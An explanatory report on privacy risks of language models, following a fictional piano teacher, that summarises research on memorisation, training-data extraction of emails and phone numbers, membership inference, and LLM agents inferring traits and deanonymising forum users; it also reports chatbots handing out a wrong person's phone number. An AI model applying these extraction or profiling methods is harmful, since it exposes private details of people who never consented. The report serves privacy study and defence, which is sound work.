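# Privacy risks of AI systems trained on personal data, and whether running open-weight models locally is a credible alternative

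## Where does personal data enter an AI system, and who can see it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers build these models from very large collections of writing, much of it copied from the web. The collections contain personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including facts the person has made public. Chatbots built on the models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in more personal data from the people who use them. One proposed remedy is to download a model and run it on one's own computer, but whether that helps depends on which data someone wants to protect and from whom.

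In 2014, Ines Varga, a fictional piano teacher, put her phone number on a web page advertising lessons. She took the page down in 2021. This year she asked a chatbot whether the tremor in her left hand could be Parkinson's disease. The phone number and the question enter AI systems by different routes, and different people can see them.

### How developers make a model, and what happens when someone uses it

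Developers start by collecting text. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a guide written for the European Data Protection Board's expert programme, lists Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the public web, as typical sources. Developers then filter out low-quality or repeated text. Software splits the rest into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. "Call Ines on 555-0142" might become eight or nine tokens.

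The next stage is pretraining. The model is a fixed scheme of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, sometimes many billions of them, called weights, which start out more or less random. Training software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 2.3 if the model gave the next piece of Ines's number a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if it gave a probability of 0.9. The software works out how much each weight contributed to the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats the process through the rest of the collection.

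That formula treats a rule of grammar and a piano teacher's phone number the same way, as tokens to predict. But grammar follows a pattern that the model can learn from millions of other sentences, and a phone number mostly doesn't, so the penalty on those digits falls only if the weights store information specific to them.

A pretrained model can continue text but is not yet very good at answering questions, so developers train it further on smaller, selected material, such as example answers and people's ratings of its replies. This fine-tuning changes the same weights again. In practice, it takes several steps. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a release with separate weights for each of six stages, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A business can also fine-tune a finished model on its own records, which is another way customers' data can enter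 the system.

When a user types a prompt, software turns it into tokens, runs them through the model's weights, picks a likely next token, appends it and repeats. Answering does not change the weights. Anthropic writes in its notice on model training that models "do not store text like a database" and cannot consult their training data after training. That description of the mechanism is fair, but a model can still reproduce some of its training text exactly, which researchers call memorisation.

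### From an old web page into the weights

Ines's number takes the path that *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traced for a real dataset, from a website to a web archive, then to a table of links, a dataset and finally a model. If Common Crawl's software visited her page before 2021, the archive has a copy, and when she took the page down, that copy remained.

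Hong and colleagues audited a random 0.1% of DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from web snapshots of 2014 to 2022. They found credit cards, passports, US social security numbers and 168 résumés they could match to people with a public presence online. Scaled up, that implies at least 136,000 such résumés in the whole dataset, and most of those they checked showed contact details. One social security number appeared in a military document posted by a social media account in the person's own name. A second site hosted the same image, so deleting the original post would not have removed it from the dataset.

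CommonPool is a collection of images, and few companies disclose whether they trained on it. For text, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted 70.2 million phone numbers in RedPajama, an open collection made for training language models. The count is rough because the detection method exceeded 80% precision for phone numbers on only five of the ten collections it covered, but even a large error would leave many phone numbers.

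AI developers also get training data from outside the open web. In its notice, Anthropic also lists datasets it buys or obtains by agreement, and says that some of its material will "incidentally" contain names and contact information. OpenAI says in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that its data "may include personal information". In *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, King and Saade (2026) add data brokers and licensed forum posts, and note that researchers have found breached datasets in some training data. So Ines's number could enter through a shop's leaked customer list even if no crawler ever saw her page. She has no practical way to find out. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reviewed what OpenAI and Anthropic published under California's new training-data law and found that neither names the specific datasets it used.

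A chatbot can also give a stranger a person's phone number that isn't in its weights, because many chatbots search the web while composing an answer. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre*, reports that a man named Fernando received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies because Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his number by mistake. When Matt Novak, a reporter, asked several chatbots for his own number, one supplied the number of a different Matt Novak near Los Angeles, while Claude, Grok and Perplexity refused. Someone in Fernando's position can't tell from the calls whether the number came from the weights, a search or a bad guess. The source matters because taking down a page can fix a search result but doesn't change weights that already exist.

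### From a question into the logs

Ines's question about her tremor travels the other way, from her to the company. According to Barberá, the app or web page sends the prompt to the provider's servers, where software runs it through the model and sends back the answer. Encryption protects the text on the way, but the server normally has to decrypt it to compute an answer. The provider may log both prompt and answer to look for faults, and may later add them to a training set. How long it keeps the log depends on the provider and the contract.

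Files and photos that she uploads go the same way, and so do "memories", which are facts kept from past conversations and supplied again in later ones. Next month's chat about piano repertoire may start with a stored note that she has a tremor. Memories belong to what *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025) calls the system, meaning everything built around the model. Storing the note leaves the model's weights unchanged but creates a second record of her illness on the provider's machines.

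Sometimes a user's question is also used for training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the privacy policies of six large US developers. All six used customers' chats for training by default, King and Saade report, and at least two chatbots offered no way to opt out. Anthropic's current notice describes a narrower practice, in which the company trains on chats that users have opted into sharing, chats they submit as feedback, and chats flagged for breaking its rules. Under either description, a sentence typed in private can become training text for a later model, just as the old web page can.

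A prompt can also contain personal data about people other than the user. If Ines had asked about her mother's tremor, the log would include her mother's illness, even though her mother may never have used a chatbot.

### Who might learn what

| Possible observer | Her phone number from 2014 | Her question about the tremor |
|---|---|---|
| Another user of the chatbot | Can get it if the model reproduces it or a search finds it | Sees it only if the chat becomes public, or if a later model trained on it repeats it |
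| The provider's staff and contractors | Could find it in the training data, among trillions of tokens | Can read it in the logs, subject to the company's own rules |
| A court or the police | Could demand the dataset, but has easier ways to find a phone number | Can order the provider to hand over what it has kept |
| A thief | Gets it by stealing the dataset, or perhaps the weights | Gets it by stealing the logs, or by breaking into her account |
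| A buyer of the company | Acquires the datasets and weights | May acquire the logs |
| Someone holding the weights | Can try to draw it out, with no limit on attempts | Learns nothing, unless her chat went into training |

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked internal documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that those prompts can include sensitive personal information. Stealing chats may take little skill. Barberá cites the security firm Wiz, which in 2025 found an exposed database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that included chat history. Other users have seen chats too. King and Saade report that in 2025, ChatGPT conversations that people had set to share turned up in search engines, and users of Meta's AI app posted private conversations to a public feed because the design confused them.

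The companies' own terms allow disclosure to courts and corporate buyers. Under Anthropic's notice, which also covers people who have never registered with it, the company may disclose personal data in response to an enforceable government request, or in a merger or bankruptcy. King and Saade add advertisers as indirect observers, because Meta uses chatbot conversations to target advertising across its social networks.

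Evidence for the last row of the table comes from an experiment. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested an openly released model, Pythia-6.9b, on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from training documents. Given the words that had preceded each one, the model completed 13.6% of them exactly. Getting memorised text out of a model this way is called extraction. In this test it required knowing what came just before the address or number in the original document, which a stranger looking for Ines may not know. A chatbot company can train its model to refuse such requests, filter the output and close the accounts of people who keep trying, but someone with their own copy of the weights faces no filter or account ban and can retrain the model to stop refusing.

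The two columns describe separate problems. One is protecting the people whose data went into training, most of whom had no say in it and many of whom have never used the product. The other is protecting the person typing. Erasing every chat after answering it would do nothing about Ines's phone number, and her question would still be in the logs even if the developer removed every phone number from the training text.

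### Open-weight, open-source and local

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its code and enough information about its training data for outsiders to study and rebuild it. Many people also call open-weight models open-source; Barberá's list of open-source models, for example, includes Meta's Llama, whose training data is not public. Running a model locally means computing its answers on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls.

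Developers disclose much less about pretraining for open-weight models than for open-source ones. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 model releases against 24 requirements for disclosing how developers had pretrained them. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19, and the 14 open-source releases averaged 16.07. Part of that difference follows from the definitions, since access to code and data counts towards both the open-source label and the score. But none of the open-weight releases gave access to training code, and only one met the requirement on disclosing public datasets. Later versions do not reliably score higher, and DeepSeek's releases fell from 6 to 3.

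So Ines can usually learn no more about whether her page went into an open-weight model than into a closed one. She could check a fully open model, such as the Swiss *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Its developers have made all the training datasets they used available for download, so she could search them for her number, but so could anybody else. Hong and colleagues make the same point about a search tool for an earlier image collection, which helped people find their own pictures but would have helped a stalker just as well.

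Open-weight models don't always run on the user's own computer. Amazon's Bedrock service runs them on Amazon's machines, and other hosting companies offer Apertus 1.5 in the same way. A prompt sent to either leaves the user's computer, just as a prompt to ChatGPT does. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but this didn't protect the people whose chats were in its exposed database, because they had used a server the company ran. An organisation can also train its own model, keep the weights secret and run it entirely on its own premises. Private individuals rarely have that option, so for them running locally nearly always means running an open-weight model.

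Suppose Ines downloads an open-weight model, disconnects her laptop from the network and asks about the tremor again. No provider receives the question, so no company's servers hold a log of it that a court could demand or a thief could steal. But if training left her phone number in the weights, every downloaded copy of the model contains it, including hers, and the developer can no longer correct or delete it in those copies.

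## What do models remember about the people in their training data?

A language model can produce a correct personal detail by chance, so it is hard to measure how often models reproduce such details from their training text. If a model completes "Call Ines on" with her real number, "555-0142", it may have memorized the number from her old web page or made up a plausible one that happens to be hers.

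### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Strictly, a model has memorised a training sequence if it gives that sequence a higher probability than the text's general predictability can explain. Extraction means getting the model to output such a sequence. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data, which can be done without extracting any text. For example, someone who already has a copy of Ines's medical file could use membership inference to find out whether a clinic had trained a model on that file.

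The first two definitions depend on the probability of a whole sequence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt p and a continuation of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ:

P(y₁…yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the software splits Ines's number into four tokens (555, a hyphen, 014 and 2) and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.95, 0.55 and 0.9. The product is about 0.28, so a chatbot that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities would write her full number in about 28 of every 100 attempts. A model with no information about Ines, guessing all seven digits, would be right about once in ten million attempts.

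Many tests use greedy decoding instead, which always takes the most probable next token. Since each of the four probabilities is above one half, greedy decoding would produce Ines's number every time. Random sampling is much less likely to reproduce a long sequence. Even if a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9, the probability of sampling 50 in a row is only about 0.005.

Researchers at first expected large language models to leak little of their training data. Earlier work had tied leakage to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones, and large language models did well on new text (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, 2025). In 2021 Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate large amounts of text and searched the output for training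 data. They recovered hundreds of exact sequences, including rare and sensitive ones, according to the summary in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) then measured what affects how much models memorize. The share of training text that a model would complete rose log-linearly with the size of the model, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt. For each factor, every tenfold increase added roughly the same amount to that share. In other model families, the effect of size held up clearly, but the effect of copies was less consistent. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training text from several models and found a way to extract some from ChatGPT.

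### Telling a memory from a good guess

The standard test from this work gives the model 50 tokens of known training text and counts a hit if the model writes the next 50 exactly. Some researchers have used much shorter passages or cleverer prompts, and a hit in those tests may be very weak evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) starts from the extreme case of a chatbot asked to repeat a sentence, which it will do whether or not the sentence was in its training data.

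Serious methods can fail in the same way. One searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a chosen quotation, and counts success as a sign of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues used it on Meta's Llama 2 and found a prompt that produced a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA finals, which Llama 2 could not have memorised because its training had ended long before.

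Their answer is a matched comparison:

1. The tester collects passages from the training data, and similar passages that can't have been in it, for example because people wrote them after training ended. The two groups should match in source, format and length.
2. For every passage, the tester gives the model the words that come before it and computes the probability of the real continuation.
3. The tester decides how many false alarms to accept, say one in a thousand, and sets a threshold that no more than that share of unseen passages would pass.
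4. The tester claims memorisation only for training passages that score above the threshold.

A passage's p-value is (1 + k)/(N + 1), where N is the number of unseen passages and k is the number of those to which the model assigned at least as high a probability. With 5,000 unseen passages, the lowest possible p-value is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%, so a stricter standard requires more unseen passages. The test is inconclusive for a training passage that doesn't meet the threshold, because the model may still have memorised it in a way that this prompt doesn't bring out.

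Cooper and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages when given the preceding 50. The false-positive floor, the rate at which the same test flags text that was never in training, was 1.84%. About 24% of the apparent hits are therefore not evidence of memorisation, but a tester who tested only training text would have attributed the whole 7.54% to it.

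With 50-token continuations, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages, compared with a baseline of 0.04% for passages thought to be outside the training data. That baseline is too high, because it came from a single passage whose text turned out to have been in the training data.

Exact completion misses passages that the model rates as very probable but not the most probable. Using the probabilities themselves, with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues could identify 2.64% of the 50-token passages and 1.06% of the 10-token ones as memorised. The 50-token figure is more than three times the share found by exact completion, and it is still a lower bound.

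Phone numbers are about as short as those 10-token passages, but they are easier to test for because their digits are much less predictable than the next few words of an encyclopaedia article. Email addresses are harder to test for. If the text has just mentioned Ines Varga and the school where she works, a good model might produce ines.varga@ followed by the school's domain without having trained on the address. Any test for memorised personal details therefore needs a baseline for how often a model would guess them correctly, and the published tests differ a lot in how good their baselines are.

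### Why memorised text may never come out

Cooper and colleagues also ran the comparison on whole books, using Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They paired each book in its training data with a newer book by the same author, which the model had not seen. The highest probability that the model gave to any 50-token passage in the unseen books was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the pair. A passage from the older book with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ therefore counts as memorised, because no passage in the comparable unseen text was that probable, even though 10⁻²⁰ is far too low for anyone ever to see the model write it.

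If a passage has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance requires about 3/p attempts. For a probability of 10⁻²¹, that means 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. By this method, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable" for text that both passes the memorisation threshold and is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

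The same arithmetic applies to a phone number. If a model gives Ines's number a probability of one in a thousand, about 3,000 attempts will probably produce it. They will also produce many wrong numbers, and a stranger would have trouble telling which one is hers. Someone who already has her number and a copy of the weights can compute the probability directly, but learns only that the number was probably in the training data.

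### Email addresses and phone numbers

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) is probably the most careful test so far of whether models remember personal details. It tests models from the Pythia family on 500 documents from the Pile, the public text collection they were trained on. Of these documents, 300 contain an email address and 200 a phone number. Maricato gave each model the text just before the address or number, collected 32 continuations, and checked whether any contained the exact address or number.

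Some addresses are so common that a model will write them almost anywhere. To exclude these, Maricato repeated every query with text from an unrelated document in front, and threw out any address or number that still appeared. On Pythia-6.9B, the largest model in the test, 83 of the 500 documents remained, or 16.6%. This is in the same range as the 13.6% that Subramani and colleagues found for the same model with other documents. The control lowered the rate for email addresses from 26.7% to 21.3%. The controlled rate for phone numbers was 9.5%.

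The average combines two very different rates, since the model leaked 35.8% of the identifiers that followed computer code, markup or a configuration file, and 12.1% of those that followed ordinary prose. Both rates grew with the size of the model. The smallest model tested, with 410 million weights, leaked 5.6% across all 500 documents.

Maricato's control catches addresses that are common everywhere, but not those a model could work out from the name and employer in the preceding text. Testing the model on similar documents from outside its training data, as in Cooper and colleagues' method, would show how often that happens. So 21.3% is a reasonable estimate of the share of email addresses this kind of query exposes, but probably somewhat too high for the share the model had memorised. Phone numbers are harder to guess from context, so the 9.5% figure for them is a more convincing estimate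 of memorisation.

As in Subramani and colleagues' test, the tester also needs the text leading up to the identifier. Anyone who has Ines's old page up to the words "call me on" usually has the number too, unless somebody has blacked it out. What happens when the wording is only roughly right? Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested this with web pages from the Pile, giving each model 200 tokens of context. With the original English wording, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B produced 329 of 4,695 email addresses and 388 of 3,000 phone numbers. GPT-J, an older model that its developers are known to have trained on the Pile, produced 726 and 495. (As a share of the attempts, email addresses leaked about twice as often as phone numbers in Maricato's test but less often from these two models, so it isn't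 clear which kind of detail is safer.)

When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the English context, the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses. Faithful translation reduced the number less in the newer multilingual models. With the context in Spanish, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B still produced 69% as many addresses as it had in English, even though a web search on a sample of the translations found none of them online. Extraction seems to depend on giving the model the same details in the same order, and a stranger who knows only that Ines teaches piano has few of those details.

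Someone who knows none of a model's training documents can still extract real email addresses from it, but can't choose whose. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) gave seven models an email header with the sender, recipient and date left blank, and let them continue. They checked the results against the public emails of Enron, a bankrupt US energy company, which are part of the Pile. GPT-J produced an average of 374 different real Enron addresses per run of 5,000 blank headers. Using the opening words of real Enron emails instead raised the average only to 413.

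Those 374 were 7.5% of the 4,963 strings in the output that looked like email addresses. The model presumably invented most of the others, though Makhlouf and colleagues checked only against Enron's emails, so some could be real addresses from elsewhere. In another experiment, a smaller model wrote 1,632 address-like strings per run and only 27 matched, so counting every such string would have overstated the verified leak sixtyfold. The model may also have produced some of the matches by following the pattern first.last@enron.com, but Makhlouf and colleagues count them because the output still reveals a real person's address.

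The models mostly produced addresses that appeared often in the training data. Over all 63 runs, they produced 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once, or about one in 600. Of the 4,422 addresses that occurred at least 50 times, they produced 1,191, or more than one in four. An address can recur many times if, for example, it is in an email signature that gets copied into every reply. If Ines's number appeared on only one page, a blank prompt would be very unlikely to produce it. The risk would be higher if a dozen business directories had copied her page, though in this data the rate hardly rose until an address had occurred about 14 times.

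### Models fine-tuned on private records

Everything in the Pile was already public, but a clinic or law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own files may be using a much smaller collection of text, with details that appear nowhere else. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tried to imitate this. They took medical and legal questions that people had posted on Reddit, invented an identity for each person, and had a model extend the exchanges into longer conversations that used the invented details. For example, a user might ask for help with an email to a doctor that contains a name, a date of birth and an email address. Because the details are fictional, no model could have learned them in pretraining.

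They fine-tuned several models on these conversations and then tried to recover the details of particular people. In the hardest version, the tester knows only the person's name. The tester can't see the weights but can see the probabilities of the tokens, and ends up with a ranked list of guesses. Furukawa and Oprea ran the same procedure on each model before fine-tuning, which shows how many of the answers anyone could have guessed. For the medical conversations, the correct answer was among the first 50 guesses this often:

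| Model and detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, city | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, email address | 5.5% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, city | 2.9% | 8.1% |

About half of the apparent success in extracting email addresses from Qwen was there before the model had any information about these people, because many addresses can be guessed from a name. The other half is leakage from the private records. Google doesn't publish Gemini's weights, but the Gemini rows show that this didn't prevent the leak. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned and questioned the model entirely through Google's interface for developers.

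The tester recovered more when they also knew what kind of conversations were in the training data and how the answers were laid out. With that knowledge, but only the person's name, the rate for cities on Qwen rose from 7.6% before fine-tuning to 22.3% after. Larger models also leaked more email addresses. When the tester had a short summary of the person's medical problem, fine-tuning raised the share of email addresses found among the first five guesses by 13.8 percentage points for the 14-billion-weight Qwen model and 4.8 points for the 7-billion one, but did not raise it for the 3-billion one.

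Fifty guesses is a lot, and a tester without the answers wouldn't know which guess was right. With only the name and five guesses, the figure for email addresses was 4.6%, up from 2.5% before fine-tuning. The set-up also makes leaks more likely in some ways. Furukawa and Oprea put the personal details in the assistant's replies, which this kind of fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce, and the same invented person could appear in several conversations. A business whose records have the details only in customers' messages might see less leakage, but one that fine-tunes on its staff's replies to customers would be training its model much as Furukawa and Oprea did.

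### What comes out when nobody is trying

All of these tests measure what a determined person can get out of a model. Most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to get anyone's phone number, and it's a separate matter how often training text turns up in their answers. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured both on the same models. They used three models with public training data, the largest of them OLMo 3 32B, and searched the full training collections for every stretch of text that the models produced. With 10,000 outputs for each type of prompt, the share containing at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text was:

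| Prompt | Outputs with a 50-token match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence close in subject to the training data, but not in it | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing at all | 1.9–41.4% |

The ranges cover the different models and training collections. When prompted with an ordinary sentence, models produced long copied passages about a tenth as often, or less, than when prompted with the opening of a real document. This is reassuring and fits what Nazare and colleagues found about paraphrasing.

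The result in the last row is stranger. Given no prompt, OLMo 3 reproduced long stretches of its training text in 41.4% of outputs, far more than in the deliberate test. Most of this text exists in many copies, such as software licences, coding exercises and page templates, but some does not. For Comma, one of the smaller models, 6.6% of the outputs without a prompt contained a long passage that occurred only once in the training data, compared with 5.1% when the prompt was the start of a training document. Chatbot users don't normally send an empty prompt, so these results are better evidence of what the weights contain than of what users will see.

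Two things limit how far these results apply to a person like Ines. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so this measure would miss one that appeared in an otherwise original answer. And Barmina and colleagues tested only pretrained models, before the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, which they note could change the rates in either direction.

### Can anyone find out whether a record was used?

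If membership inference worked, Ines could use it to check whether a developer had trained on her page. It can also hurt her. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of people with Parkinson's disease, anyone who can show that her record was among them learns her diagnosis.

Membership inference works badly on large language models. Testers usually report its performance as AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) scaled up one of the strongest known methods, which requires training many comparison models. Their comparison models had up to a billion weights. The method did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below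 0.7 under practical conditions. The conference version, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), adds that many verdicts on individual records were so unstable that they were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. Al Sahili and colleagues point out that the records most exposed to membership inference were not the ones most exposed to extraction.

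The difficulty comes partly from scale. As *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains, one record leaves a weak trace among trillions of tokens, and outsiders can rarely assemble similar data for the comparison models. Near-copies also make it unclear what counts as membership. If three directories had copied Ines's page and the developer had used only the directories, the training data would contain her number but not her exact page.

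Better results in some earlier papers came from flawed tests. A popular benchmark uses Wikipedia articles on older events as training examples and articles on newer events as examples from outside the training data. Maricato ran a simple word-counting program on it, without using a language model, and the program scored an AUC of 0.97 by telling old articles from new ones. On a fairer benchmark, the same program scored 0.65, and none of Maricato's tests on the language models' outputs added a statistically significant amount to that score. In late 2026, researchers were still arguing about how to score these methods, as in the position paper *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026).

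Some people can be exposed even when membership tests perform poorly on average. Maricato cites a 2026 *Nature* study of medical image classifiers by Knolle and colleagues, in which the average score could be close to chance while a small group of patients was highly exposed. Maricato's own experiments also found this. The membership tests failed on the collection as a whole, yet the model reproduced the exact email address or phone number in 83 documents. A company that reports a low average AUC has therefore shown very little about its most exposed customers. Ines also can't treat a positive result on her own page as proof that the model was trained on it.

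### Current chatbots

Much less is known about the large commercial models that most people use. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got four of them to reproduce text from published books, ranging from a few per cent of a novel to nearly all of it (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). So commercial models do memorise some text, and their safeguards don't always stop them from reproducing it. But a bestseller is copied and quoted online far more often than a piano teacher's phone number, so these results may not apply to personal details.

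There is no test for personal details comparable to Maricato's test on a current flagship model. The email and phone number tests on pretrained models only covered models up to about seven billion weights. Outsiders can't repeat them on a commercial chatbot because they don't have the training data to check the answers against, and Maricato notes that companies increasingly withhold the token probabilities as well. Going by size alone, today's chatbots should have memorised more than Pythia or GPT-J. But they refuse many requests for private contact details, and their developers may have filtered the training data better. Nobody outside the companies has the data to work out the combined effect of these factors, and a refusal only shows that the model didn't reveal the detail in that conversation.

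## What can a model reveal about someone it never memorised?

Some privacy risks don't depend on what a model has memorised. Suppose Ines Varga also posts on a piano forum under an invented name. She complains about the tram to the conservatory, mentions that her first pupils now have children of their own, and asks which pieces are easier on a weak left hand. A stranger can paste those posts into a chatbot and ask where the writer lives, how old she is and whether she is ill. The model can answer using clues in the posts, even if it has memorised nothing about Ines.

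Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that researchers have fixed on verbatim memorisation while larger risks like this one get little attention. They divide privacy incidents into five categories, and had a language model sort 1,322 AI privacy papers from leading conferences of 2016 to 2025 into them:

| Category | What happens | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
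| Training data leakage | A model reproduces text it was trained on | 48.4% |
| Direct chat leakage | Conversations get out through a breach, a court order or terms the user didn't understand | 43.6% |
| Indirect context leakage | An assistant passes on something from a chat, file or account it can read | 2.0% |
| Attribute inference | A model works out a trait from text or photos | 5.8% |
| Attribute aggregation | A model searches the web and collects scattered facts about someone | 0.2% |

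The count shows that the last three categories were neglected, with about 8% of the papers between them. Fewer than half the papers concern training data, and that group includes work on membership inference, deletion and model theft. Much of the second group is about encrypted or on-device computing. The count therefore doesn't show a fixation on verbatim memorisation, and it can't show which risk does the most harm.

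Mireshghallah and Li call the risk of models reproducing pretraining text "overrated" but consider the risk from fine-tuning real. The extraction tests mostly support this view, although models do reproduce some contact details from pretraining when given the text that immediately preceded them. Whether the neglected risks are larger depends on how well these other methods work.

### Inferring traits from ordinary writing

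Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of a post about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before the sunset prayer, and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the Asian Games. The post doesn't state the writer's location or age, but the place names and the tea suggest Doha, and someone who was at school in 2010 is probably about 28 to 33 now.

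In 2024, Staab and colleagues showed that a language model could infer traits such as location, income and education from people's online comments in a single pass. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, split the job among four copies of a model. One plans, one collects posts, one extracts traits, and one resolves contradictions. They tested this system, AutoProfiler, on SynthPAI, a set of comments by invented people whose traits are known. The share of correct answers was:

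| Trait | Tool that looks for stated details | Staab's method, GPT-5 | AutoProfiler, GPT-5 | AutoProfiler, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 21.2% | 71.9% | 84.8% | 75.0% |
| Income | 26.2% | 68.4% | 78.9% | 50.0% |
| Location | 29.5% | 84.5% | 89.7% | 81.3% |
| Occupation | 40.7% | 78.2% | 97.5% | 85.5% |
| Place of birth | 62.8% | 89.4% | 94.8% | 92.0% |

Profiling a real Twitter account with GPT-4 cost $0.59 and took about 30 seconds. Du and colleagues estimate that a person would need an hour and cost 50 times as much.

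The gain over Staab's method may be smaller than the table suggests. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, ran both on SynthPAI with the same model, GPT-4o, and they scored almost the same, 88.3% for AutoProfiler and 88.7% for the older method. Khan and colleagues also used real Reddit histories, 93,591 comments by 208 people, after removing comments that directly gave away the answer. On age and sex together, Staab's method scored 92.1%, although it failed on seven people with very long histories. AutoProfiler couldn't finish 64 of the 208 and scored 57.0%. Khan and colleagues' own system finished them all and scored 84.6%. (Guessing would get sex right about half the time, and an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.)

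The system also cites the posts behind each inference, typically about 3% of a person's history. Given only those posts, a model got 51.9% of the answers right, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts. A few harmless-looking remarks can therefore reveal a lot. However, the same tool could show Ines which of her posts to delete.

Inferences about health are harder to assess. AutoProfiler inferred an average of 86 attributes per person from Reddit posts, including health conditions, but Du and colleagues had no true answers to check them against, so they could only judge whether each inference followed from the posts. Ines could still lose pupils over a wrong guess that she has Parkinson's disease.

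A model can infer some traits from text that isn't about them. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats from posts on other subjects. Its F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, was 0.80, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. But these users were popular members of partisan forums, who may be easier to classify than most people. On a debating site where users had stated their party, the score was 0.69.

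A model can infer some personal details even from the ads a person sees. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash descriptions of the ads that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians. It identified the party preference of about 40% of them correctly, compared with 20% for guesses drawn from national statistics. It did no better than those guesses on income. On a smaller sample, the best models beat six human judges on education and employment, and Chen and colleagues estimated that the models cost 1/223 as much as the judges.

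### Putting a name to an account

Traits become more dangerous when they can be used to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this is possible. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

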